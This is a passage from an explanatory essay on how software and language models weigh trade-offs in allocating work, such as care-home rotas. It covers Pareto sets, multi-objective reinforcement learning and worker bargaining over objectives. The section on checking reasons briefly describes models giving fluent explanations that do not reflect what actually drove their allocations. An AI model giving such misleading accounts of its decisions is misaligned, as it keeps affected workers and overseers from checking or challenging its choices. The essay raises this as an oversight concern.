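Decancq and Lugo see this as a way to avoid the problem that undermines most methods of setting weights, because it doesn't require anyone to derive values from data or impose one person's weights on everyone else. Some pairs stay unranked, however, and their number grows as the range of weights widens. They quote James Foster and Sen, who thought that people were unlikely to arrive at a unique set of weights but that it was "not really necessary to make agreed judgements in many situations".

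*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) adopts a similar account of unranked options from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They start from the set of preference orderings that a person may reasonably hold. Two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to members of a jury, who may represent different views within a single person.

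For the four rotas, the scores at three weights on hours are:

| Rota | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hours 90, rest 40) | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| B (hours 60, rest 80) | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| C (hours 72, rest 57) | 63 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| D (hours 60, rest 40) | 48 | 50 | 54 |

Suppose the staff and the manager agree only that the weight on hours should be between 0.4 and 0.5. B beats every other rota throughout that range, so they can choose B without settling the exact weight. A and C are unranked because C is ahead at 0.4 and A is ahead at 0.5, but this doesn't affect the choice, since B beats both.

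If they can agree only on a range from 0.4 to 0.7, the rule no longer picks a winner. From best to worst, the order is B, C, A at 0.4 and A, C, B at 0.7. The rule therefore leaves these three unranked relative to one another and eliminates only D, which was already dominated.

Checking the two ends of the range is enough here. The gap between two weighted averages changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so if one rota scores higher at both ends, it scores higher everywhere in between. With more than two dimensions, software would check the corners of the region of admitted weightings, which is still quick.

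In the ordinary units used earlier, a weight of 0.4 on hours makes an extra paid hour a week worth 10 more minutes between shifts, and a weight of 0.7 makes it worth 35. B ranks above A if staff value that hour at less than 20 minutes, so to choose between the two, the home only needs to ask staff whether the hour is worth more or less than 20 minutes to them.

Decancq and Lugo also describe studies that try many random weightings and report how often each country comes first, second and so on. With weights spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.7, B would come first 57% of the time and A 43%. These percentages are useful, but choosing B because it comes first more often treats every weight in the range as equally credible. In this example, that choice is the same as the one a single weight of 0.55, the middle of the range, would give, and the home would need a reason to think the middle is right.

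### Why no weighted average puts rota C first

The wider range does not rule out C, even though C never has the highest score. On a graph with hours on the horizontal axis and rest on the vertical axis, B is at the upper left, A is at the lower right, and C is between them. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the weights determine how steep it is. The best rota at given weights is the first point that a ruler held at that slope touches as it slides in from the top right.

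A straight line from B to A passes through a rest score of 64 where hours are 72. C has the same hours but a rest score of 57, seven points below the line, so the ruler touches A or B before C at any angle.

Sen and the philosopher Isaac Levi disagree about whether the manager may choose an option like C. Sen would allow any option that the partial ranking does not place below another. C qualifies because no single option beats it under every admitted weighting. Levi would allow only options that are best under at least one admitted weighting, which leaves A and B.

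Levi's rule is attractive because a manager who chose C could not defend the choice with any weighting in the range. But if no single weighting is correct, it is less clear why a choice must be best under one of them. C is also a reasonable compromise, since it is never more than 9 points behind the leader at weights between 0.4 and 0.7. The same is true of B, but A is 12 points behind at 0.4.

The care home could also alternate between rotas. If it ran B for three weeks in every five and A for the other two, average hours would be 72, the same as C, and average rest would be 64, compared with C's 57. If only the five-week averages matter, alternating beats C, and C can be dropped from the list. If a carer can't make up in one week for the sleep she lost in another, the comparison is misleading, because the weeks on A, with a rest score of 40, may do harm that the weeks on B, with a score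 of 80, don't undo.

In that case, though, a weighted average was the wrong formula. Formulas that penalise low scores more heavily, such as the harmonic mean, can put C first. If the home allows such formulas as well as different weights, C passes Levi's test too. Decancq and Lugo describe dominance analysis, which assumes agreement only on a few basic properties of the formula and leaves even more pairs unranked.

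### How software finds the options

*Multi-objective optimisation* is the search for good options when there are several objectives. Wang distinguishes two basic ways to do it. A *scalarised* method combines the objectives into one score and returns the option with the highest score. A *Pareto* method returns all the undominated options and leaves the choice among them for later.

Searching for the Pareto set by maximising a weighted average many times with different weights would never find C. A common remedy is to maximise one objective while setting a minimum for the others. If the software maximises hours among rotas with a rest score of at least 50, A drops out and C beats B by 72 to 60. Changing the minimum step by step will find the other undominated rotas. The minimum works like a floor during each search, but here it is only a tool for finding options, and nobody is owed that level.

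Wang's example of Pareto methods in practice is liver allocation in the United States. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of versions of seven schemes for distributing livers. One scheme ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each version, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They plotted the results to show which versions were dominated by others, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

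Once policymakers choose a version of the allocation policy, it ranks the candidates for every liver automatically, so surgeons don't have to weigh regional fairness against deaths each time an organ becomes available. A delivery platform or warehouse could similarly simulate several allocation rules on a few months of past work, choose one from the undominated set and use it until the next review. The rule would contain fixed trade-offs, but people would have chosen it after seeing its simulated effects on pay, rest and delivery times.

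Removing dominated options becomes much less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose there are 1,000 rotas with random scores that are independent across dimensions. With two dimensions, about seven rotas on average would be undominated. With six, about 270 would be. If the home treated hours and rest for each of ten carers as separate dimensions, there would be 20 dimensions, and on average fewer than one of the 1,000 rotas would be dominated. The home would then have to rely almost entirely on the range of weights to narrow the options.

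### Learning with several rewards

Rostering software usually picks one plan at a time. A delivery platform's decisions also affect its later options, since a courier sent across town now will be far from the restaurants in an hour. *Reinforcement learning* suits such problems. A program takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward.

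Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain a version in which the reward is a list of numbers, or vector, with one entry for each objective. A dispatcher might receive separate rewards for deliveries, couriers' earnings and their rest. If *R_t* is the reward vector at step *t*, the value of a policy is the vector

v = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, or equally if it is 1. Since *v* has several entries, it doesn't by itself rank the policies. A *utility function*, *u*, turns it into a single number.

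If the designers know *u* in advance, the program can learn one policy that maximises it. If they don't, or expect it to change, the program can learn a set of policies that are best under different versions of *u*, and the people affected can choose among them while the system is running. If their priorities change, they can switch policies without retraining the program. Vamplew and colleagues describe a system by Harland and colleagues that monitors how a user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the system apologises, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and picks a different policy.

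The function *u* applies to the totals, which matters unless *u* is a weighted sum. Suppose *u* is the lower of two scores, and a courier gets 100 for earnings and 0 for rest in one week, then 0 and 100 in the next. Each week alone has a value of 0, but the two-week average is 50 for both goods, so *u* is 50. The method therefore treats rest next week as making up for exhaustion this week, unless the designers add a separate objective or minimum for each week.

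Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that most of these algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research uses two to four. Six dimensions of job quality plus labour cost would make seven objectives, and treating workers separately would add more.

### Whether one reward number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number, is enough to explain intelligence in all its forms. They argued that one number could represent weighted combinations of goals, and that methods with several objectives solve special cases and would not usually generalise.

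Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a vector with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can't select options in dents in the Pareto set, such as rota C. And no single number can represent a strict order of priority between goods that vary continuously, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in pay. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that in a weighted sum, a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another.

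These objections are stronger against weighted sums than against single numbers in general. A geometric or harmonic mean is a single number that can reward balance. Any complete ranking of a finite list of rotas, even one with strict priorities, can be expressed by giving each rota a score, so one number per rota is enough to pick one once someone has decided how to rank them all.

The objection is stronger when a program learns over time, because standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step. With a weighted sum, the total is the same whether the program combines the objectives at each step or at the end, but this isn't true of a minimum or a product, as the courier's two weeks show. For those, replacing the vector with one reward per step can change which policy is best.

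Both sides also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, which seems to favour Silver and colleagues, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues note that the relative importance of these drives changes with circumstances; for example, food matters more to a hungry animal. They accept that a program with one reward might develop several internal goals in the same way, but think building them in is more practical.

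Vamplew and colleagues' best arguments for keeping objectives separate in work allocation concern oversight. If a carer gets a late shift followed by an early one, a system with separate objectives can show which trade-off it made and what a different one would have produced, whereas a system with a single score can show only that this rota scored highest. They propose a cycle in which the program computes a set of policies and runs one of them, and an overseer reviews the outcome. The overseer can then change the trade-off without retraining the program, which is difficult with a single learned total. A composite index with published weights and component scores would provide some of the same information, so the advantage is greatest where the reward mixes the components before anyone sees them.

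### Unranked or equal

Wang argues that separate objectives leave another problem unsolved, because optimisation software can't distinguish unranked options from equal ones. A scalarised method gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. The method can't represent options that are unequal even though neither is better.

A Pareto method can't show whether one undominated option is better than another, equal to it, or incommensurable with it. Wang gives the example of choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Neither dominates the other. One person may prefer the first, a second may be indifferent, and a third may find the two incommensurable, but the Pareto set is the same for all three. The set can even contain two options when one is obviously better. If eating cake is one of the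 objectives, preventing the Holocaust does not dominate eating a piece of cake.

Whether two rotas are equally good or unranked affects how a manager should choose between them. If they are equally good, a saving of one euro is enough reason to choose the cheaper one. If they are unranked, a small improvement to one need not settle the choice.

Wang describes three ways in which the failure could matter:

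- If values have no exact exchange rates, no exact weights can represent them correctly, so a system that requires such weights can't fully follow people's values.
- People may hesitate to trust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard.
- Data on past choices can mislead a system that learns from them. A person who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked at random, or come to prefer it only after long thought.

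The concern about trust seems the weakest for a rostering tool. Wang concedes that people have long used ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices either, and have mostly been happy with it. The concern about data is more practical. A manager's past rotas don't show which choices reflected a judgement about rest and which were arbitrary, so a system trained on them would learn both as preferences.

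Wang suggests using an *ensemble*, a group of scoring models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the system prefers it. If the options tie in every model, the system treats them as equal, and if the models' results differ, it reports a hard choice. This resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury, with unanimity required for a verdict. The ensemble assumes that no single correct set of weights exists, unlike *robust optimisation*, which is designed to perform well when the correct weights are unknown.

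In the care home, two models with weights of 0.4 and 0.7 would be enough to apply the rule for ranking pairs. But Wang describes models that each select the best option. The model at 0.4 would select B, the one at 0.7 would select A, and no model in between would select C. An ensemble that collected only these selections would follow Levi's rule and give the manager two rotas to choose from. An ensemble that compared every pair would follow Sen's rule and give the manager three. Wang's ensemble is a concept that he has not tested, and it would be slower and more expensive than a single model.

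### Who settles an unranked choice

An agent can recognise a hard choice without resolving it. For Wang, resolving it means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. Wang argues that no current AI agent can change its objectives this way, because even systems that modify their own rewards do so within a framework that people designed.

An employer might not want a scheduler with that ability anyway, because its objectives would be harder to track and it could drift from what the staff and managers had agreed. Wang also thinks that some trade-offs may be for people to make, even if software becomes able to make them. The remaining options are to ask a person or pick at random.

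The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. This is feasible for a weekly rota but not for a warehouse whose software makes, say, 20,000 assignments a day. If 5% of them involved unranked options and a supervisor spent one minute on each, a day's reviews would take almost 17 hours. Wang accepts that stopping to ask would often defeat the purpose of automation. For small, frequent decisions, a random pick is fast and may be fair, because the bad assignments won't always go to the same people. But it would be a poor way to decide who works on Christmas Day, because people will expect a reason.

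Bao and colleagues, writing about language models, argue that multi-objective learning "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy". A list of undominated options shows what is possible but not who has the right to choose. They want systems to detect conflicts between values and pass unresolved cases to an accountable body. Current systems seem poor at detecting such conflicts. In a small pilot with 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information, only 13.7% of the responses from four models fully recognised and handled the problem.

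Leaving the choice to a manager could let price decide the trade-off between hours and rest, rather than just break ties between equal rotas, which would be fair. Suppose the weight on hours can range from 0.4 to 0.7 and rota A costs €50 a week less than B. A manager could pick A every week and defend each choice, because some weights in the range favour A. But A beats B only when the weight on hours is above 4/7, so after a year of these choices the home would in effect have used a weight above 4/7 throughout.

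The home can reduce this risk by treating cost as another dimension with its own range of weights, instead of considering it only at the end. It can also record which rotas were unranked each week and which one the manager chose. If the manager chose A in 50 of 52 weeks, the staff can see the implied weight and object to it.

A series of unranked choices can also leave everyone worse off. A manager might replace rota A with B, then replace B with a rota that scores 90 for hours and 35 for rest. Neither swap breaks the rule, since each new rota is unranked against the one before. But A dominates the final rota, which scores the same for hours and lower for rest. The software should compare each revision with all the earlier drafts that are still available, not only the latest.

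Disputes about the range are harder to avoid. If the weight for hours can be at most 0.55, B is the only choice. If it can be as high as 0.6, A is an option again as well. Under a single index, a manager who wanted A would have to persuade people that 0.6 was the right weight, but under this rule the manager only has to show that it is a reasonable one. Widening the range can never add a ranking and often removes one, so it gives more discretion to whoever makes the final choice.

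Fixing the range before anyone sees the rotas would make it harder to choose limits to get a particular result. The home could base the limits on the trade-offs its staff report, but then one carer with extreme views could leave almost every pair unranked. Using only the middle 80% of answers would prevent this. The home should still look at the answers it leaves out, because some may come from people with unusual needs, such as a carer whose medical condition makes short gaps between shifts dangerous. A floor on those gaps would protect that carer better than a wider range for everyone.

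## Values stated in words and weighed by a language model

A good care-home manager fits the rota around what she knows about her staff, such as that Ana has classes until June and that Bea worked the last two Christmases. She rarely works from numerical weights, and might not be able to say how much rest an extra paid hour is worth. A capable language model can read this kind of knowledge, so an employer could describe in ordinary language what a fair rota respects and leave the weighing to the model.

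Words can express conditional wishes, which the fixed weights in Lee and colleagues' study could not. Staff would also be more willing to debate a written principle in a meeting than the value of β.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the best theoretical support for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters to someone. Preferences also change, adapt to bad conditions and differ between contexts, and they don't show which of them a system should satisfy. They would instead align each system with norms that suit its social role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car.

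Most research takes the other approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and only 9% based values on principles. In 87%, the method maximised a utility function. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four influential works, most of which are about training models on human feedback.

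For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the norms of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, admits when a choice is hard and leaves it to the person, and refuses to harm others. An allocator of work has a more difficult role because it serves staff, employer and residents at once. For systems that affect several parties, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms that the parties negotiate and that none of them could reasonably reject. In a care home, these might include:

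- Nobody closes one night and opens the next morning unless the alternative is an unstaffed shift.
- Weekends and holidays even out over the year.
- Medical appointments and caring duties come before other requests.
- Nobody gets worse shifts because they complain less or need the money more.
- If two rotas are both defensible, the manager sees both, with a note of who loses what.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms like these more easily than on a formula that ranks every outcome. If people can't agree, the designers could use the norms people would accept in a hypothetical agreement, or each party could run its own system. But separate systems don't work for a rota, because it binds everyone on it, and relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever guesses what people would accept.

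They also accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people are happy to trade one good for another. Much of rostering is like this, since moving someone from Tuesday to Wednesday is rarely a moral question. Some rostering decisions can raise moral questions, such as who works on Christmas night.

### Turning words into a rota

Language models have so far been bad at writing whole rosters directly. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) replaced the numerical weights in 15 published nurse-rostering problems with phrases. A weight of 1 became "slightly prefers", 2 "prefers", 3 "strongly prefers" and 100 "far more serious". When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to produce the roster itself, it never found an optimal one, and in 13 of the 15 cases it broke a hard constraint or returned no roster. When the same model wrote a program for an optimiser to run, nine rosters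 were optimal and the other six were within two penalty points of optimal.

The second method works much better, but it reintroduces numerical weights, which the model has to choose for the program. Goel and colleagues scored the rosters using the original weights, which the model never saw. A model could therefore lose points for a reasonable interpretation, such as weighting "strongly prefers" five times as heavily as "slightly prefers".

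*MAPLE* (2026) includes a test in which fairness becomes more important after a staff survey. The system is instructed to raise the fairness penalty by 8, so someone has already decided how much more fairness matters.

Other designs also leave the weighing to conventional software. *StaffPro* (2025) argues that just prompting a model for a schedule would hardly work, and connects the model to a separate scheduler and a set of stated objectives. In *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (2025), a language model predicts when clinicians are available, and an optimiser with a strict order of priorities builds the schedule. The resulting schedules covered every shift and distributed shift types more evenly than past schedules, but their effects on clinicians' well-being and fatigue have not yet been measured.

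Translation can also change the priorities without anyone noticing. Goel and colleagues tested their own method, which makes the model write in a formal grammar, on 75 problems with ranked wishes, and it got 92% right. In five of the six errors, it gave up a wish in order to save money, although the wishes were supposed to come before savings. In the sixth, it gave top priority to the wishes it should have given up first. A carer who read only the written request would have no reason to suspect either kind of mistake.

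### Exchange rates recovered from choices

A model can more plausibly do the weighing itself in small decisions, such as who gets one task. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 200 people and 21 language models to play a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. For each of 315 projects, the manager saw the difference in expected accuracy between the worker and the AI system, and a rating from −100 to 100 of how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than their usual work. Each model answered every question 40 times.

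Collins and colleagues calculated from the choices that people treated about 3.5 points of enjoyment as making up for one point of accuracy. People would typically give a project to a human worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI if the worker would enjoy it at least 35 points more than their usual work. People also gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving them a pleasant one.

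Most models gave enjoyment some weight too, but the amount varied widely, even between models from the same company. Thirteen of the 21 differed significantly from people, and eight of those required more enjoyment than people did to offset one point of accuracy, up to about 25 points. At that rate, enjoyment can never outweigh a difference in accuracy, because accuracy differed in steps of five points and even the smallest gap would require 125 points of enjoyment on a scale that ends at 100.

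In a second experiment, with 600 new participants, each project was labelled as low, medium or high stakes. People's exchange rate rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 6.1 at high stakes. The models' rates also rose, usually by much more. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes 19 gave it less. In five models, enjoyment never overrode accuracy at high stakes. So an employer who adds "this is important" to a prompt may change how the model weighs enjoyment against accuracy far more than they realise.

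People recruited online made these hypothetical choices, so the results show what an American public finds reasonable rather than what good managers do. Every choice was also between a person and a machine, whereas a care home mostly has to choose between two people, both of whom can lose out.

### When the question changes

A manager with settled values should give consistent answers to different versions of the same question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. In some prompts, they asked for the most the person would pay for each of two options. In others, they asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two. If a model applied one set of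 values throughout, both methods would give the same difference in value between the options.

Even with 15 answers averaged for each question, the methods disagreed by more than chance in 20 to 42 of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six comparisons, they favoured opposite options. The models may be no worse than people, who are also inconsistent when they state what they would pay, but Ford and colleagues did not put the same questions to people. Still, a roster that depends on how someone phrased the question is hard to defend to the carer who got the bad shift.

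*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) finds a related weakness in models that stand in for survey respondents. The models matched how often people chose each attribute fairly well, but they did not reliably match how people traded one attribute for another. In a care home, a model might correctly predict that carers like both free weekends and extra hours but get wrong which they would give up.

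*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them hand out tasks one at a time to 12 recipients of unequal ability. Each model's score was its efficiency, measured by successes per unit of cost, multiplied by its fairness, measured by how evenly it spread the tasks. The best model scored 30.1. A rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, and assigning tasks at random beat 15 of the 20 models.

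Limiting the length of the models' answers made their allocations less equal, while threats and temptations in the prompt made them more equal. The recipients were small language models, and Shi and colleagues counted every extra task as a benefit, so the results are weak evidence about allocating work to tired carers. They do show that a model's allocations can depend on features of the prompt that have nothing to do with anyone's claim to the work. Care home managers would also want to know whether the order in which a prompt lists staff affects who gets a shift, but nobody seems to have tested this for rosters.

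### Language models in charge of staff

The best-known deployment is a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs, an AI start-up, opened in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as manager. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the policy it had written, then in August dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models and gave repeated warnings before recommending the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

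Nearly any manager would object to 17 late arrivals, so the case is weak evidence of how Luna weighs competing goods. The forgotten policy is more relevant, because agreed norms are no use if the agent doesn't recall them when it decides. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026) reports that other workers spoke with disgust about working under an AI agent. Andon Labs has also given an agent called Mona full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the start-up.

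Experiments have found conflicting responses to AI managers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In five other studies, people working under a manager based on GPT-3, now a very old model, reported lower status and more negative emotions.

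Nobody appears to have published a study in which a language model draws up real rosters from principles the staff agreed on, and researchers then measure how the staff fare. The case for this approach therefore rests on theory and on experiments with hypothetical choices.

### Weights that come from training

Wang argues that using written principles still involves a single score, because developers combine several aims into one reward when they train the model. Wang includes Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a list of written principles. On this view, training sets the trade-offs before the care home writes down its values.

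A model trained on a single reward need not end up with one fixed exchange rate. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, every model's rate changed with the stakes. But the home still gets exchange rates that nobody chose with rosters in mind, and they may change when it switches models.

Wang also doubts that language models make choices. In Wang's view, a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would say and has no objectives of its own to weigh. This matters for decision theory, but less for a carer, who has to work the assigned shift whether or not the model chose it. If a model's text determines the rota, staff need to know which trade-offs that text contains.

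The more practical worry is that a model may not be able to tell a hard choice from a tie. In Collins and colleagues' study, all ten models with measurable reasoning produced more of it when enjoyment and accuracy conflicted. That may not show that they recognized a hard choice. Wang rejects a similar signal, how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options, because uncertainty and equality can produce it too. Nine of the ten also reasoned less at high stakes, where a good manager would presumably think harder.

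### Principles that conflict

Role norms can themselves produce hard choices, as Wang argues against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Suppose a single parent on the care home's staff can never work Sundays. The principle "weekends even out over the year" counts against giving her every Sunday off, "caring duties come before other requests" counts in favour, and neither principle settles which has priority.

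In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes this point as part of a general argument against fixed statements of values. He writes that an instruction to be helpful and harmless is "a statement of the conflict" between the two. When the system acts, it must apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Data on what people chose also can't establish what they ought to choose, which is Hume's point. The system's operation can also change what the words mean. For example, "reasonable notice" is fairly clear when a manager writes one rota a month, but much less so once software can redraw it every hour.

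Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data on people's choices doesn't help if the values behind those choices conflict, and keeping several objectives separate doesn't help if the meaning of those objectives changes.

Spizzirri's own account gives good reason to think rostering can avoid the trap, which applies only when a specification stops being revised. Even a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision. A care home could review its principles every few months and add a ruling after each dispute, for instance that someone who never works Sundays takes more bank holidays. These rulings would settle priority in the kinds of cases that have come up, much as legal precedents do. A person would still need to decide new kinds of conflict.

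### Checking the reasons and the weights

Language models can explain a rota fluently, but Spizzirri warns that an explanation can be clear and convincing without reflecting how the system reached its answer. In Shi and colleagues' study, the limit on answer length affected the models' allocations, but the models would probably not mention that limit if they had to justify an unequal allocation.

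Human managers also give reasons they didn't act on. But with a model, the home can rerun the same decision many times, changing one fact at a time. If the stated reason for giving Bea the late shift is that she had worked the fewest, the home can raise her count and see whether the shift goes to someone else. This can expose a false reason, though it won't reveal everything that influenced the decision.

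Workers also need some way to challenge the weighting. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Even a system with the right objective can fail the people it affects if they can't check what it does. If a model weighs the cases itself, staff have no published weights to object to.

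A home could use Collins and colleagues' method to estimate the trade-off rates its model applies. The model would choose one rota from each of hundreds of invented pairs, and the home would publish the rates those choices imply. Collins and colleagues' first experiment took 12,600 answers from each model, a modest number for software to collect. The home would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or someone edited the prompt, and test routine and urgent weeks separately.

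It may be simpler to have the model propose numerical weights from the agreed principles and let the staff correct them before an optimiser uses them. This reintroduces numbers, but it uses language models for the task they have done best in the rostering tests, turning a description into a program.

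## Objectives negotiated between workers and employers

Staff can correct the weights that a language model proposes, but the employer still decides whether to accept their corrections. Labour lawyers such as Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to share in that decision. On this view, the main problem with work-allocation systems is who has the authority to set the objective, and better measures of well-being won't solve it. The weights given to workers' interests and the firm's are terms of employment, like the hourly wage, so the two sides should bargain over them and renegotiate them when conditions change.

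### What measurement leaves open

Suppose the care home knew exactly how its staff trade paid hours against rest, and had combined the two into a score, *W(x)*, for each rota *x*. It also has to pay for the rota. A simple objective that covers both is

f(x) = λ × W(x) − cost(x)

where λ (lambda) is the number of euros a week the home will spend to raise the score by one point. The weights inside *W* concern goods that all go to the staff, so the staff can in principle supply them. But λ divides money between the staff and the owner. The staff would like it to be high and the owner would like it to be low, and a survey can no more discover the right value than it can discover the right wage.

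With equal weights, rota B scores 70 and rota A scores 65. If B costs €50 a week more, the software selects B only when λ is above €10 a point. If nobody at the home sets λ, the supplier's default setting determines how much of the home's money is spent on rest.

The two sides could bargain over a budget instead. The software would then pick the highest-scoring rota that costs no more than an agreed amount above the cheapest one. If A is the cheapest, an allowance of €60 a week gives the staff B, and an allowance of €40 leaves them with A. Owners will probably find a budget easier to accept because they know the maximum extra cost in advance, whereas a λ of €10 commits the home to every improvement that costs less than €10 a point, however many there are.

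Measurement is still necessary when workers and employers bargain. Representatives who don't know how differently Ana and Bea value a short gap between shifts may use up their bargaining power on a rule that helps neither. They can use surveys and individual preference models to work out what to ask for.

### Workers who redesigned their software

In *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) worked with a labour union and 75 unionised hotel room attendants, all women, to study an app that orders room-cleaning assignments. In three workshops, 69 attendants described how the app had changed their work. Five who knew the software particularly well then had two one-hour sessions each, in which they proposed changes and reviewed mock-ups of the group's ideas.

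Attendants used to get a paper list and clean the rooms in whatever order suited them. Some changed all the linen first, then did the bathrooms. Most versions of the app now set the order, and one attendant complained that it sent her far away when she could have done a nearby room first. Everyone in the design sessions wanted to choose their own order again. The most restrictive version showed only one room at a time. Many attendants found this stressful, and many had got that version removed by working with management.

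Some versions of the app already let attendants choose the order of their work, so the obstacle for the other attendants was a setting that someone else controlled. This supports the view that authority matters more than measurement. However, most participants were heavily involved in making changes at their workplaces, and attendants without that experience might find management less responsive.

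Ride-hailing drivers have fewer ways to get a setting changed. For *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) recruited 24 drivers, 10 through a driver advocacy organisation and 14 through Reddit. Twenty needed the income to meet basic needs. Nineteen joined focus groups or interviews about their well-being, and 16 took part in four design sessions, where they worked through five situations, such as matching rides to drivers and defending themselves against a passenger's accusation.

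Incentives were one of the drivers' main complaints. Uber's "Quests" pay a bonus for completing a set number of trips. Uber doesn't reveal how it decides which Quests to offer each driver, and drivers can't switch once they have chosen one. Uber's rewards programme showed high-ranking drivers the length and direction of each trip, but drivers who used this information to turn down trips could lose their rank and, with it, access to the information.

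The drivers' proposals included having workers and platforms configure incentives together and having drivers pool their data. Joint incentives come closest to bargaining over the objective, because a bonus changes which trips are worth taking. Pooled data would help drivers bargain, since one driver alone can't tell whether others get better offers. The drivers tried to consider the interests of platforms and customers, but no platform was there to accept or refuse their ideas.

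The OECD working paper *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports an experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers took part in the simulation and joined consultations with managers and representatives of the works council, which employees elect to represent them. The results show that such consultations can lead to agreement on a design that participants believe will preserve the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

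The experiment gives some reason to think that negotiation can find designs that benefit both sides, because people who know the work are well placed to spot improvements on a dominated option. It provides less evidence on conflicts within the Pareto set, where someone has to pay the extra €50 for rota B. People also agree more easily in a simulation than when somebody's budget is at stake, and the working paper includes a call for tests with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

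### Contract limits on what software may assign

Some union contracts already restrict allocation software. In the hotels that Spektor and colleagues studied, each room is worth a number of credits, and the contract limits how many credits an attendant has to complete in a day. Attendants check the app to see how many they have left, and use the limit to push back when a supervisor adds more rooms. One attendant had worked with her local union to lower the contract's limit on checkout rooms, which are rooms whose guests have just left.

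A limit like this is a constraint, so it protects the attendants whatever the software's objective is. But the protection depends on how much work a credit represents. Hotels now encourage guests to decline daily cleaning, which leaves more to clean at checkout, so a room can take more work than it did when the two sides agreed on its credits. Attendants often earn no credits for helping a guest in the corridor. The union therefore has to keep renegotiating what a credit covers.

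Agreements can also restrict the data a system uses. In 2021, the delivery company Just Eat and two Spanish unions agreed that the company's algorithms would not use data such as a worker's sex or nationality, and that workers' representatives would get information about the rules behind the algorithms.

An agreement on the objective itself would need to be more detailed. The two sides could replace a bare weight with a trade-off in ordinary units, such as 15 more minutes between shifts for each paid hour given up, and set a weekly budget. They could also include a test, such as a list of twenty past weeks with the rota the software should choose for each. If an update made the software choose a different rota for any of those weeks, the employer would have to justify the change or reverse it.

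### The main laws and when they apply

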